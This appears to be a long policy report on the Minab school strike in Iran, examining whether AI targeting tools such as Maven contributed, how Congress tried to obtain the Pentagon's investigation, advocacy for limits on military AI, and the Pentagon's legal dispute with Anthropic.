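If Maven's recommendation at Minab drew on the same database as the file a reviewer opened, the two would have agreed, and a busy officer could have mistaken the same old entry for confirmation from a second source. More time would not have helped much unless the officer also checked something new, such as a recent image or a public map.

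Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If that is right, the Pentagon gave targeting staff a very fast tool when it was already short of people who could check the tool's output.

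### The records that would settle it

In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections against civilian harm. A few records could largely settle whether AI contributed to the Minab strike. The table assumes that Maven logs its users' actions, as most software of this type does.

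| Question about the school | Record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a person or a program first list it as a target? | The history of its entry in the targeting database |
| Did Maven recommend it, and how highly? | Maven's target lists for 28 February, including earlier drafts |
| Did Claude process anything about it? | Logs of requests to the model that mention the site |
| How long did anyone spend checking it? | The times at which reviewers opened and approved the file, and how many others they approved that day |
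| What warnings did staff see? | The alerts attached to the site, and who dismissed them |
| Did staff have reason to expect Maven to catch the error? | Maven's manuals and training material from before the strike |

The first record should be easy to find. The Post reported that every site in the database has a "basic encyclopedia" number and that an agency is responsible for keeping each number up to date. For the school, that agency was probably the DIA or CENTCOM's own intelligence staff.

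The manuals would probably be the least sensitive to release, since they need not contain intelligence about Iran. They would also clarify what "overreliance" means. If the Pentagon or Palantir had told staff that Maven would catch outdated intelligence, the staff relied on that assurance, and much of the blame would shift to whoever gave it. If the manuals included a warning that Maven would not catch it, some of the people preparing targets did not understand the tool they were using.

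## What can Congress do when the Pentagon does not answer?

Congress can compel the Pentagon to hand over documents, but almost all the ways to do this need a majority. Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2026, and nearly all the lawmakers pressing for the Minab report were Democrats. By early December, none of their efforts had made the report public. Their position will improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

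| Tool | Who can use it | What it can force | Use over Minab by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing | Joint letters in March, July and October |
| Hearing | The committee's chair | Public questioning, though not full answers | Democrats raised the strike at hearings on other subjects |
| Subpoena | The committee's majority | Documents or testimony, often after a long fight | None known |
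| Limit on funds | Both chambers, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Loss of money until officials comply | In the Senate committee's draft defense bill |
| Impeachment | A House majority, then two-thirds of the Senate | Removal from office | The House sent the articles to committee |

### Why the Pentagon can ignore a letter

No law generally requires the Pentagon to answer a letter from members of Congress. Departments answer many such letters anyway, partly because a committee chair who gets no reply can call a hearing, issue a subpoena or try to cut a budget. Members of the minority party can't do any of these things alone, so officials who ignore a letter signed only by them risk little more than bad press.

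In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that individual members of Congress, including a committee's senior minority member, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee delegates it to them. This position has a practical basis, since 535 members can send far more requests than a department could treat as binding, and committees can decide which ones matter. But it works badly when the president's party holds the majority and does not want to ask questions.

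The minority has two stronger options. A 1928 law requires agencies to supply information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart. Administrations of both parties have resisted such requests, and courts have not settled whether members can sue to enforce them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that they could, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

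A single senator can also delay military promotions, which the Senate usually approves in batches without objection. In 2020 Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, held up more than 1,100 of them to find out whether the Pentagon was blocking the promotion of an officer who had testified in Trump's first impeachment. She got her answer within weeks, although the officer had by then decided to retire. Duckworth also signed the July letter about Minab, but she and her colleagues did not threaten a hold in it or cite the 1928 law.

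### The letter of 13 July

Kirsten Gillibrand led this letter to Hegseth and Cooper. All 25 signers were Democrats, according to Senator Gallego's office, and all had signed the first Senate letter in March. They made four requests, with a deadline of 20 July:

1. finish the investigation and give Congress the complete, unredacted version
2. provide an unclassified version suitable for public release
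3. submit a plan listing the specific steps the Pentagon would take to prevent another such strike
4. brief Congress on the investigation and on those steps.

The Pentagon could easily put off the first request because it was still describing the investigation as unfinished and the senators could not force anyone to approve the findings within a week.

Officials had less reason to delay the briefing, because they could have described any corrections they had already made without waiting for final findings. The military reportedly made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, although it is unclear how many were in place by July. No public record shows that the Pentagon met any of the four requests by the deadline.

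### Kuhestak, Lamerd and the letter of 8 October

Representatives Ansari, Jacobs and Crow, who had led the House letter in March, wrote to Hegseth again in October as part of a group of more than 50 House Democrats. They were responding to a strike on 1 September that hit a wedding in the town of Kuhestak. The strike killed five civilians, including boys aged four and 16, and injured dozens, according to the letter, which Crow's office published.

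The lawmakers cited a Washington Post report that US Navy aircraft had launched six weapons at a communications complex near the house where the wedding was taking place, and that one had missed. An official familiar with the operations told the newspaper there was a "high likelihood" that the United States was responsible. Vice President JD Vance said he was skeptical but acknowledged that the incident was under investigation.

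If the Post's account is right, the failure at Kuhestak differed from the mistaken choice of target at Minab. The target at Kuhestak may have been legitimate, but a weapon went astray near a house full of people. A more accurate targeting database would not have prevented that, although a better estimate of the danger to people nearby might have.

The third strike cited in the letter hit a youth sports hall in Lamerd on 28 February and killed 21 civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon denied responsibility, but weapons experts found the damage consistent with the Precision Strike Missile, an American weapon.

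The lawmakers asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 October. They asked whether US forces had carried out the Kuhestak strike, what the target was, what risk to civilians planners had expected, and whether an independent officer was investigating. They also asked again about the Minab inquiry and when its findings would be delivered and published. An official could have answered the Minab question in a few lines without revealing anything secret.

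They asked a more probing question about Lamerd: whether the Pentagon had conducted an initial review of possible American involvement, then an assessment of whether it had more likely than not harmed civilians, then a formal 15-6 investigation, and whether later information had changed the results. The answers would show whether the denial rested on a real investigation or a quick early check.

The lawmakers also asked how many reviews, assessments and investigations into civilian casualties in Iran the military had started and completed since the war began. In May, Cooper had told senators that one investigation was active. An updated figure would indicate how seriously CENTCOM was looking into reports of civilian deaths, even if every file stayed secret.

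No reply to the October letter appears to be public. The letter's deadline was eight days before the midterm elections on 3 November, and Bloomberg had reported that officials planned to hold back the Minab report until after the vote. A month after the election, the Pentagon still does not seem to have released the report.

### Hearings and subpoenas

Congress has gotten more information from hearings than from letters. Most of what the Pentagon has said on the record about civilian protection in this war came from officials answering questions in committee, including Cooper's figures on the cuts to his staff.

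The majority party decides what a hearing is about and whom to invite, so Democrats had to raise Minab at hearings on the Pentagon's budget and policy, where each member usually has about five minutes. A witness can use up much of that time, or say that an investigation is unfinished, and then the next member changes the subject. A hearing devoted to the strike would let members return to questions a witness had avoided.

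A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. A committee can issue one by majority vote, and many House chairs can do so alone. No committee appears to have issued one for the Minab report in 2026.

Even a majority can struggle to enforce a subpoena against the executive branch. Congress can refer the official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not usually bring charges when the president has claimed executive privilege (a right to keep some internal communications confidential). Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in 2012 over documents about a failed gun-trafficking operation, and a judge ordered the Justice Department to hand over more of them in 2016. Each chamber can also detain people who defy it, but neither has done so for about 90 years.

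Most disputes end in a compromise, and a credible threat can speed one up. In March 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed a cable in which American diplomats had warned about the collapse of Afghanistan. The State Department at first offered only a briefing and a summary. McCaul then threatened to hold the secretary of state in contempt, and after about two months in all, the department let him and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, read a redacted copy. A similar compromise over Minab might let a few lawmakers see the report fairly quickly without releasing any of it to the public.

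### How the travel limit works

In June, senators from both parties tried to restrict Hegseth's travel funds instead. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would let his office spend no more than 25 percent of those funds until he submitted "unredacted civilian harm investigations", including the one into Minab, and all relevant supporting documents, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

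This is the most significant action that Republicans in Congress have taken on Minab, because they had a majority on the committee. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) took it as a sign of frustration in both parties. The frustration went beyond Iran. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

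The funding limit is better designed than the letters. It would give Hegseth a reason not to delay, since the money would stay frozen for as long as the inquiry took. The supporting documents should also include the investigator's interviews, and perhaps records of how staff used Maven.

Withholding money also has weaknesses. Hegseth would have to give the material to Congress but would not have to publish it. The senators' other demands include investigations of three strikes in Yemen in April 2025, one of which killed at least 70 people at a port, and unedited video of US attacks on boats that the administration says were carrying drugs. If Hegseth has to deliver all of this before he gets any money back, he gains little by handing over the Minab report alone.

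The sum is also tiny compared with the $1.15 trillion in military spending that the House authorized in its version of the bill. The pressure therefore falls mostly on Hegseth himself, and he may be able to avoid some of it because he often flies on military aircraft and other accounts may cover part of the cost.

### Have such limits worked before?

The closest precedent is the previous year's defense law, which Trump signed in December 2025. It withheld a quarter of the same travel budget until Hegseth gave the Armed Services Committees unedited video of the boat strikes. That week, members of the two committees could watch video of the first attack, but Hegseth refused to release it to the public. Six months later the senators were again demanding unedited video, so they evidently had not received everything they wanted.

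That result is discouraging, but the earlier limit was also much weaker. The table shows when each limit would start to restrict travel if the office spent its travel money evenly through the fiscal year, which begins on 1 October.

| | Law for fiscal 2026 | Senate draft for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Share withheld | 25% | 75% |
| Share available at once | 75% | 25% |
| Available money runs out | End of June 2026 | End of December 2026 |

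By this estimate, Hegseth's office would still have had travel money when the senators wrote the new limit in June, so the first attempt is weak evidence about whether the second would work. If the new limit became law in December, the office would have only a few weeks of permitted spending left.

An administration can also break a spending limit without much consequence. In 2014 the Obama administration moved five Taliban prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had spent money illegally, but nobody was prosecuted. Hegseth's staff might be more careful, because officials who process travel payments would have to approve each violation, but enforcement would not be automatic.

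### Will the limit become law?

The limit has no force unless it is in the final bill. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Negotiators from the two chambers must then agree on a single text, and they often drop provisions that only one chamber wanted.

On 3 December lawmakers were still weighing what to include in the bill, according to The Washington Sun, so it was unclear whether the travel limit would survive. If it does, Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop it, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. If negotiators drop it, Democrats could try again in 2027, but the next defense bill would probably not become law until the end of that year.

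### The attempts to impeach Hegseth

Impeachment is the most severe of these tools, but it is not designed to produce documents. The House brings charges by a simple majority, and the Senate can remove the official by a two-thirds vote after a trial. The House has impeached only two cabinet secretaries, Secretary of War William Belknap in 1876 and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas in 2024, and the Senate convicted neither.

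Democrats tried impeachment first. In April, Ansari and 13 Democratic co-sponsors introduced six articles against Hegseth (Ansari, McBride and colleagues, *Impeaching Peter B. Hegseth, Secretary of Defense of the United States*). She accused him of war crimes, including the attack on the school in Minab. CBS News' *House Democrats file articles of impeachment against Hegseth* reported that another article charged him with obstructing congressional oversight. The resolution went to the House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican majority had no reason to take it up.

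Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had often clashed with Trump, got further. He introduced eight articles of impeachment on 15 September, mainly over the war in Iran, which he said Hegseth was waging without Congress's approval (Lee, 2026, *Republican Congressman Introduces Articles of Impeachment Against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth*). Speaker Mike Johnson sent the House home early to avoid a vote before the elections, and the resolution expired.

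Massie reintroduced the articles on 9 November, adding military operations since September. The resolution was privileged, so the House had to deal with it within two legislative days, as DeCamp (2026) explained in *‘He Was Very Effective at Killing Schoolchildren’*. This allowed a single member to force a vote that his party's leaders did not want.

In the impeachment article that cites Minab, Massie charged that Hegseth had created the conditions for the bombing by ignoring laws meant to reduce civilian casualties, according to Klasfeld's summary of the 34-page text, *Hegseth’s impeachment resolution* (2026). The article does not accuse Hegseth of ordering an attack on a school. This charge is more practical to pursue than a war crime because the House could look for evidence in staffing and budget records without first proving who chose the target. But the House would still have to show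 that the cuts contributed to this strike, which is hard without the Pentagon's report.

Unlike Ansari, Massie did not include an article about obstructing Congress. Three of the other seven concerned the war in Iran, and the rest covered:

- the killing of more than 220 people in strikes that the resolution called extrajudicial
- the suppression of political opponents' free speech
- the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro
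- the war in Yemen.

Members might therefore have voted for impeachment while caring little about Minab, or wanted the Minab report but objected to several other charges.

### The vote of 10 November

The House was expected to vote on Hegseth's impeachment on 11 November, but Republicans moved first. On the evening of 10 November, the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to the Judiciary Committee, which effectively ended the attempt (NPR, 2026, *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth*). Massie was the only Republican to vote against the motion (Santaliz, 2026, *GOP House rejects Hegseth impeachment effort*).

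Eleven Democrats missed the vote because of traffic, timing and other circumstances, as St. George (2026) reported in *Why 11 Democrats missed key House vote on Hegseth impeachment effort*. The motion passed by seven votes, so it would have failed, 215 to 211, if all eleven had voted against it and nothing else had changed. But 18 members were absent, according to EconoTimes' *18 House Members Did Not Vote* (2026). If the other seven had also attended and voted with the Republicans, the motion would have passed, 218 to 215.

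Defeating the motion would only have kept the articles on the floor. Some members who wanted a debate might still have voted against impeachment, and removal would have needed 67 votes in a Republican-controlled Senate.

Vance argued that impeachment had become a show and that Congress "has so many tools for registering its policy disagreements". That is a reasonable objection to impeaching a secretary over policy, but it is less convincing on Minab, because lawmakers had already tried letters and hearings and the administration still had not given them the findings.

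Massie has said he will not bring another resolution, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* (2026). Unless the committee acts, which is very unlikely, his articles and Ansari's will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A member could introduce new ones in the next Congress.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will take control in January (Popli, 2026, *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in January*). The majority party chairs every committee, so Democrats will decide which hearings to hold and whether to issue subpoenas. Republicans will not be able to block a subpoena if a committee's Democrats agree on it.

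Adam Smith and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the two Armed Services Committees, are the most likely chairs. Smith signed the October letter, as did Meeks and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. Reed signed the July letter. The Pentagon will therefore probably face the same questions from people with the power to act if it does not answer.

A committee could first send another letter that repeats the request for the report and sets a date after which it would issue a subpoena. It could demand the interviews and supporting records as well as the final report, and call Cooper or the unnamed investigating officer to testify. Executive privilege would be a more serious obstacle than classification, especially for messages between the Pentagon and the White House about when to release the findings.

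The House investigation into Pat Tillman's death is an encouraging precedent for such an inquiry, although it also shows the limits. American soldiers in Afghanistan accidentally killed Tillman, a former football star who had joined the Army, in 2004, and the Army at first said he had died under enemy fire. After Democrats won the House in 2006, its oversight committee held public hearings and questioned Donald Rumsfeld, who had been defense secretary when Tillman died. The hearings drew wide attention to the false account. But the White House withheld some documents, and so many officials said they could not remember that the committee could not establish who was responsible.

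A Minab inquiry would have one advantage over the Tillman case, because an investigating officer has already interviewed the people involved. If the committee obtained those interviews, witnesses would find it harder to say they had forgotten.

Democrats may also try again to impeach Hegseth. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, told NPR that Hegseth has "got to go", but has not committed to another attempt. If Democrats stayed united, they could pass articles of impeachment without Republican votes, but they would be far short of the two-thirds of the Senate needed to convict. An impeachment inquiry would do more to get answers about Minab than another quick floor vote, because courts have sometimes given the House more access to evidence when it is considering impeachment.

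Hegseth might leave before any of this happens. Santaliz noted reports that he was on "thin ice" with Trump officials. Impeaching him would then have little purpose, but the report would still belong to the Pentagon, and a committee could demand it from his successor.

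## What does the Friends Committee on National Legislation want, and what is the Pentagon's case for military AI?

The Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL) wants Congress to limit how the Pentagon uses AI to choose targets and control weapons. Pentagon leaders argue that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of its rivals, and that people already make the final decisions. FCNL uses the Minab strike as its opening example, although the strike supports some of the group's demands better than others.

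### A Quaker lobby takes up military AI

Quakers founded FCNL in Washington in 1943, and it has lobbied against war ever since. It bases its priorities for each two-year Congress on suggestions from hundreds of Quaker congregations and groups and from its own staff and governing committee. FCNL's *Legislative Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026) includes restricting existing weapons and the development of new ones. In the preamble, FCNL warns that the rapid development of AI is testing humanity's ability to monitor and regulate it.

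FCNL disagrees with the Pentagon about much more than AI. It wants lower military spending, and in October it publicised an appeal by religious groups in *Faith Communities Urge Congress to Oppose the $1.15 Trillion Pentagon Budget* (2026). Safer targeting software would therefore meet only a small part of what FCNL wants.

Allen Hester set out the AI campaign on 10 November in FCNL's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026). Hester described Minab as one of many reasons for the new focus and announced that FCNL had joined Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition. FCNL is also lobbying Congress for "responsible regulations and guardrails", which could mean anything from a reporting requirement to a ban. Hester seems to want to limit the military's use of AI rather than end it, and quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology but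 preventing it from dominating humanity".

Stop Killer Robots has more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries. In a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, it called for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It wants "meaningful human control over the use of force", which means a person must understand and decide each use of force, not simply approve what a machine suggests.

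### Does Minab support the campaign?

Hester's facts about the strike are mostly right, including the count of more than 160 lawmakers. The death toll of "at least 168" was out of date, and the "girl's school" also taught boys, but neither mistake affects the argument.

Hester wrote that, according to early reporting, overreliance on AI "may be partly to blame". This fairly summarizes Bloomberg's investigation, but the investigation came out in September, and officials quoted in the earliest reports mostly blamed people and old data.

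It is less clear that Minab belongs in a campaign against killer robots. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* defines autonomous weapons as systems that select targets and apply force to them based on sensor processing "rather than human input". A Tomahawk fired at a building that planners had chosen in advance does not fit that definition. A treaty covering only such weapons would not have applied to the strike on the school.

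The strike is a better example of weak human control, since people reportedly approved the target based on an old database entry. Hester's article also covers this problem, because FCNL objects to AI in "targeting" as well as in the weapons themselves.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hester also cites the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic, which makes Claude. Hester says Anthropic lost its contract because it opposed the Pentagon's "plan" to use AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

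According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's demand for the freedom to use Claude in these ways does not show that it planned to do so.

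Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It had already accepted many other military uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also said Anthropic had proposed that officials call it for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Outside government, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control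 over lawful uses of essential technology.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can't remove a software company's executives, and a commander should not have to negotiate with the company during a battle. Its fear of sabotage has less support in the record. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude once it was running on Pentagon systems, so the company could enforce its limits only through its contracts. Both sides also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and the lawsuits are about the penalties it imposed instead.

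On 27 February, the day before the strike on Minab, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally used for foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. But he allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months, which covered the start of the war.

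Hegseth made the designation under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one version as unlawful retaliation for the company's public views and blocked the wider bans. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

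On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. The full court does not seem to have ruled on the request by early December, so the designation that the appeals court upheld still stands.

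Anthropic's two limits would probably have made no difference at Minab. Even if Claude helped prepare the target, people approved the strike, and the company already allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis.

The dispute does, however, support FCNL's decision to lobby for legislation. A company's contract terms bind only its own customers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. A law would apply to every vendor. It would also narrow what the Pentagon could demand under its own formula, because any use Congress prohibited would no longer be among the "lawful uses".

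### Allies with different demands

On 17 April, 20 faith leaders made a similar case in a letter to the heads of the Armed Services Committees. FCNL did not sign the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, has published. Axios, which first reported it, called the signers religious leaders, but they include academics and people who run technology organisations as well as six rabbis and a Catholic monsignor.

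The faith leaders want a legal "human-in-the-loop" requirement. A person would have to examine the choice of target, confirm that it complies with the rules of war, and give clear approval before forces could strike "any AI-recommended target". They would allow exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defense, where delay is dangerous.

This demand is more relevant to Minab than a ban on killer robots, because it covers software that recommends targets for people to approve. Its effect would still depend on how carefully people checked those recommendations, since an officer could read the old database entry, see nothing wrong and approve the target.

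The faith leaders also rejected the idea that "a defense contractor, a technology executive, or a Cabinet secretary acting unilaterally" should decide when a machine may kill. They therefore partly agree with Hegseth's objection to Anthropic, but do not want him to decide alone either.

Other groups have asked for more. MPower Action Fund's *Tell Congress* is a petition for an outright ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2024, Public Citizen and 13 other groups urged the United States to declare that it would never create or deploy killer robots, and to work for a treaty banning them. Common Dreams reported that the signers included the American Friends Service Committee, a separate Quaker organisation.

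Some people with Pentagon experience want safeguards too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight* describes a June letter from a group that included Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI policy. They presented their request as echoing Vice President Vance's calls for tighter limits, which suggests they hoped to win Republican votes. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also proposed using the defense bill.

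| Group | What it wants | How |
|---|---|---|
| MPower Action Fund | No lethal autonomous weapons | A ban passed by Congress |
| Public Citizen and allies | No American killer robots | A US declaration, then a treaty |
| Stop Killer Robots | A ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest | A treaty |
| Faith leaders | Human review and approval of every AI-recommended target, with exceptions | A US law |
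| Carson, Beall and colleagues | Safeguards for lethal autonomous weapons | The defense bill |
| FCNL | Guardrails and meaningful human control | US law, and international rules through its coalition |

A US law would be the quickest of these to affect the Pentagon, but it would not restrain China or Russia. A treaty could restrain them only if they joined and complied.

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argued that a treaty can work even without the major powers. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she cited the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and said that powers that at first objected to such rules "eventually abide by" them. But the United States has joined neither treaty, and it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Several European countries decided in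 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. The treaties have probably made these weapons rarer, but governments have returned to them when they felt threatened.

### Speed and China

Hegseth's main argument for military AI is speed. In a speech at the National War College on buying weapons, he used the word "speed" more than 25 times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January, he argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that might not always do what its users intended.

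He seems to mean two things by speed. One is buying and supplying new technology faster. In a speech at SpaceX, he said mergers among defense companies had made it hard for new firms to win Pentagon business and had left "a risk-averse culture", as quoted in Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*. The other is acting faster in battle. He has said AI can make sensing 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as fast, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*.

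Buying AI faster doesn't have to endanger civilians if the military still tests what it buys, but choosing targets faster is riskier because it can leave people less time to notice that a building is a school.

Hegseth also told the SpaceX audience that the United States must win a "strategic competition" for supremacy in AI and autonomous systems. Hester called this an arms race "narrative" used to justify investment, and named China as the rival. The argument predates this administration. Under President Biden, the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones, partly to offset China's missile advantage in a possible war over Taiwan.

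Competition with China is a serious reason to develop some kinds of autonomy. If a hundred drones attack a ship at once, its crew may not have time to approve each shot. The faith leaders accept exceptions for cases like this. But competition with China is a poor reason to rush the review of a fixed building like the school in Minab.

Coyle answered the argument that rivals will build these weapons anyway by saying that the United States is neglecting its "ability to set the global agenda". The United States could plausibly set the agenda for its allies, many of which buy American weapons and train with American forces, but it's much less certain that China would follow.

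### Existing policy on human judgment

A Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, also requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials can cite it, along with Hegseth's statement in April that a human is in the loop, to argue that a new law is unnecessary.

The faith leaders replied that the policy's main terms are vague, that it contains waivers, and that a defense secretary can change it without asking Congress. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because even someone who trusts the current wording has no guarantee that it will last.

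### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee in April that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would have been part of a larger command. On 30 September, he instead announced a full combatant command under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a separate military service. He was speaking at a Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia.

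The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force", according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Oliverio (2026) described it as a response to a buying system that has not kept pace with technology in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Hegseth said the lesson of the war in Ukraine was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars.

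The Pentagon wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027, and a smaller team called Project Agincourt will spend the next year preparing for it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each military service will also set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon needs legislation to create the command, so Congress could attach conditions. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would already allow a similar command. Critics interviewed in an article carried by Common Dreams expected the command to add waste and duplication, and to slow adoption of the technology it is supposed to promote.

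Xinhua, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the Pentagon had requested $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, as part of an attempt to triple its spending on autonomous warfare.

Hester presented the command as evidence that the Minab strike had not slowed the Pentagon down. That seems right, but the command is mainly about drones and robots, many of which may still have human operators. CENTCOM was using Maven long before Hegseth announced the command, and stopping it would not change how Maven ranks targets.

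Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, will help lead it. Both men know the technology well, but their companies could profit if the study recommends buying more of it.

### Could better AI protect civilians?

The most attractive argument for military AI is that it could save civilian lives. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that automation could make strikes more accurate, help commanders see where civilians are, and improve estimates of the damage an attack would cause. Unlike soldiers, software also doesn't get tired or frightened.

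Minab gives this argument some support, since software that checked targets against public maps could have flagged the school.

Campaigners reply that the results depend on what commanders want from the software. Coyle said that "a sole focus on achieving maximum lethality is inherently incompatible with civilian protection". Commanders can use a more accurate tool to attack more targets, and the total number of mistakes can then rise. For example, a military that misidentifies 1 percent of 200 targets makes two mistakes. If new software halves the error rate but commanders strike 1,000 targets, they will make five.

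The evidence so far favours the campaigners. Airwars found no sign that early versions of Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and the Pentagon cut its civilian protection staff while expanding its use of AI. Better software might still help. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing how often its targets are wrong, with and without Maven.

The faith leaders wrote that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine", a moral objection that a lower error rate would not resolve. But that objection does not apply to software that only warns people away from a target. FCNL could support such a tool and still demand human control, and the Pentagon could adopt one without waiting for Congress.

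The Pentagon does not appear to have replied publicly to FCNL. It had little reason to, since FCNL addressed its demands to Congress.

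## Would the AI rules before Congress have prevented the strike?

The AI rules that members of Congress proposed in 2026 probably would not have prevented the strike. Most are meant to keep a person in charge of decisions to use force, and people approved the strike on the school. A few provisions cover software like Maven that recommends targets, but none would clearly have corrected the old database entry. A requirement to recheck old targets before attacking them would have been more likely to prevent the strike.

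### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon first published Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive applies to weapons and treats them differently depending on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The requirement for human judgment applies to both.

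Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base or ship from incoming missiles, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not ban any type of weapon.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The US government said at UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes violations hard to prove, though it may be sensible for engineers who have to design very different weapons.

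The main gap in the rules for a case like Minab concerns software that helps people choose targets. Because Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire anything, the directive doesn't tell staff how to check its recommendations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said the military had used many AI tools to plan strikes in Iran. He said planners with different expertise normally check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a decision.

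Clark's concern is reasonable, but the reported problem at Minab was simpler, in that the record behind the site was ten years old. Discovering that didn't require understanding how Maven ranked the site.

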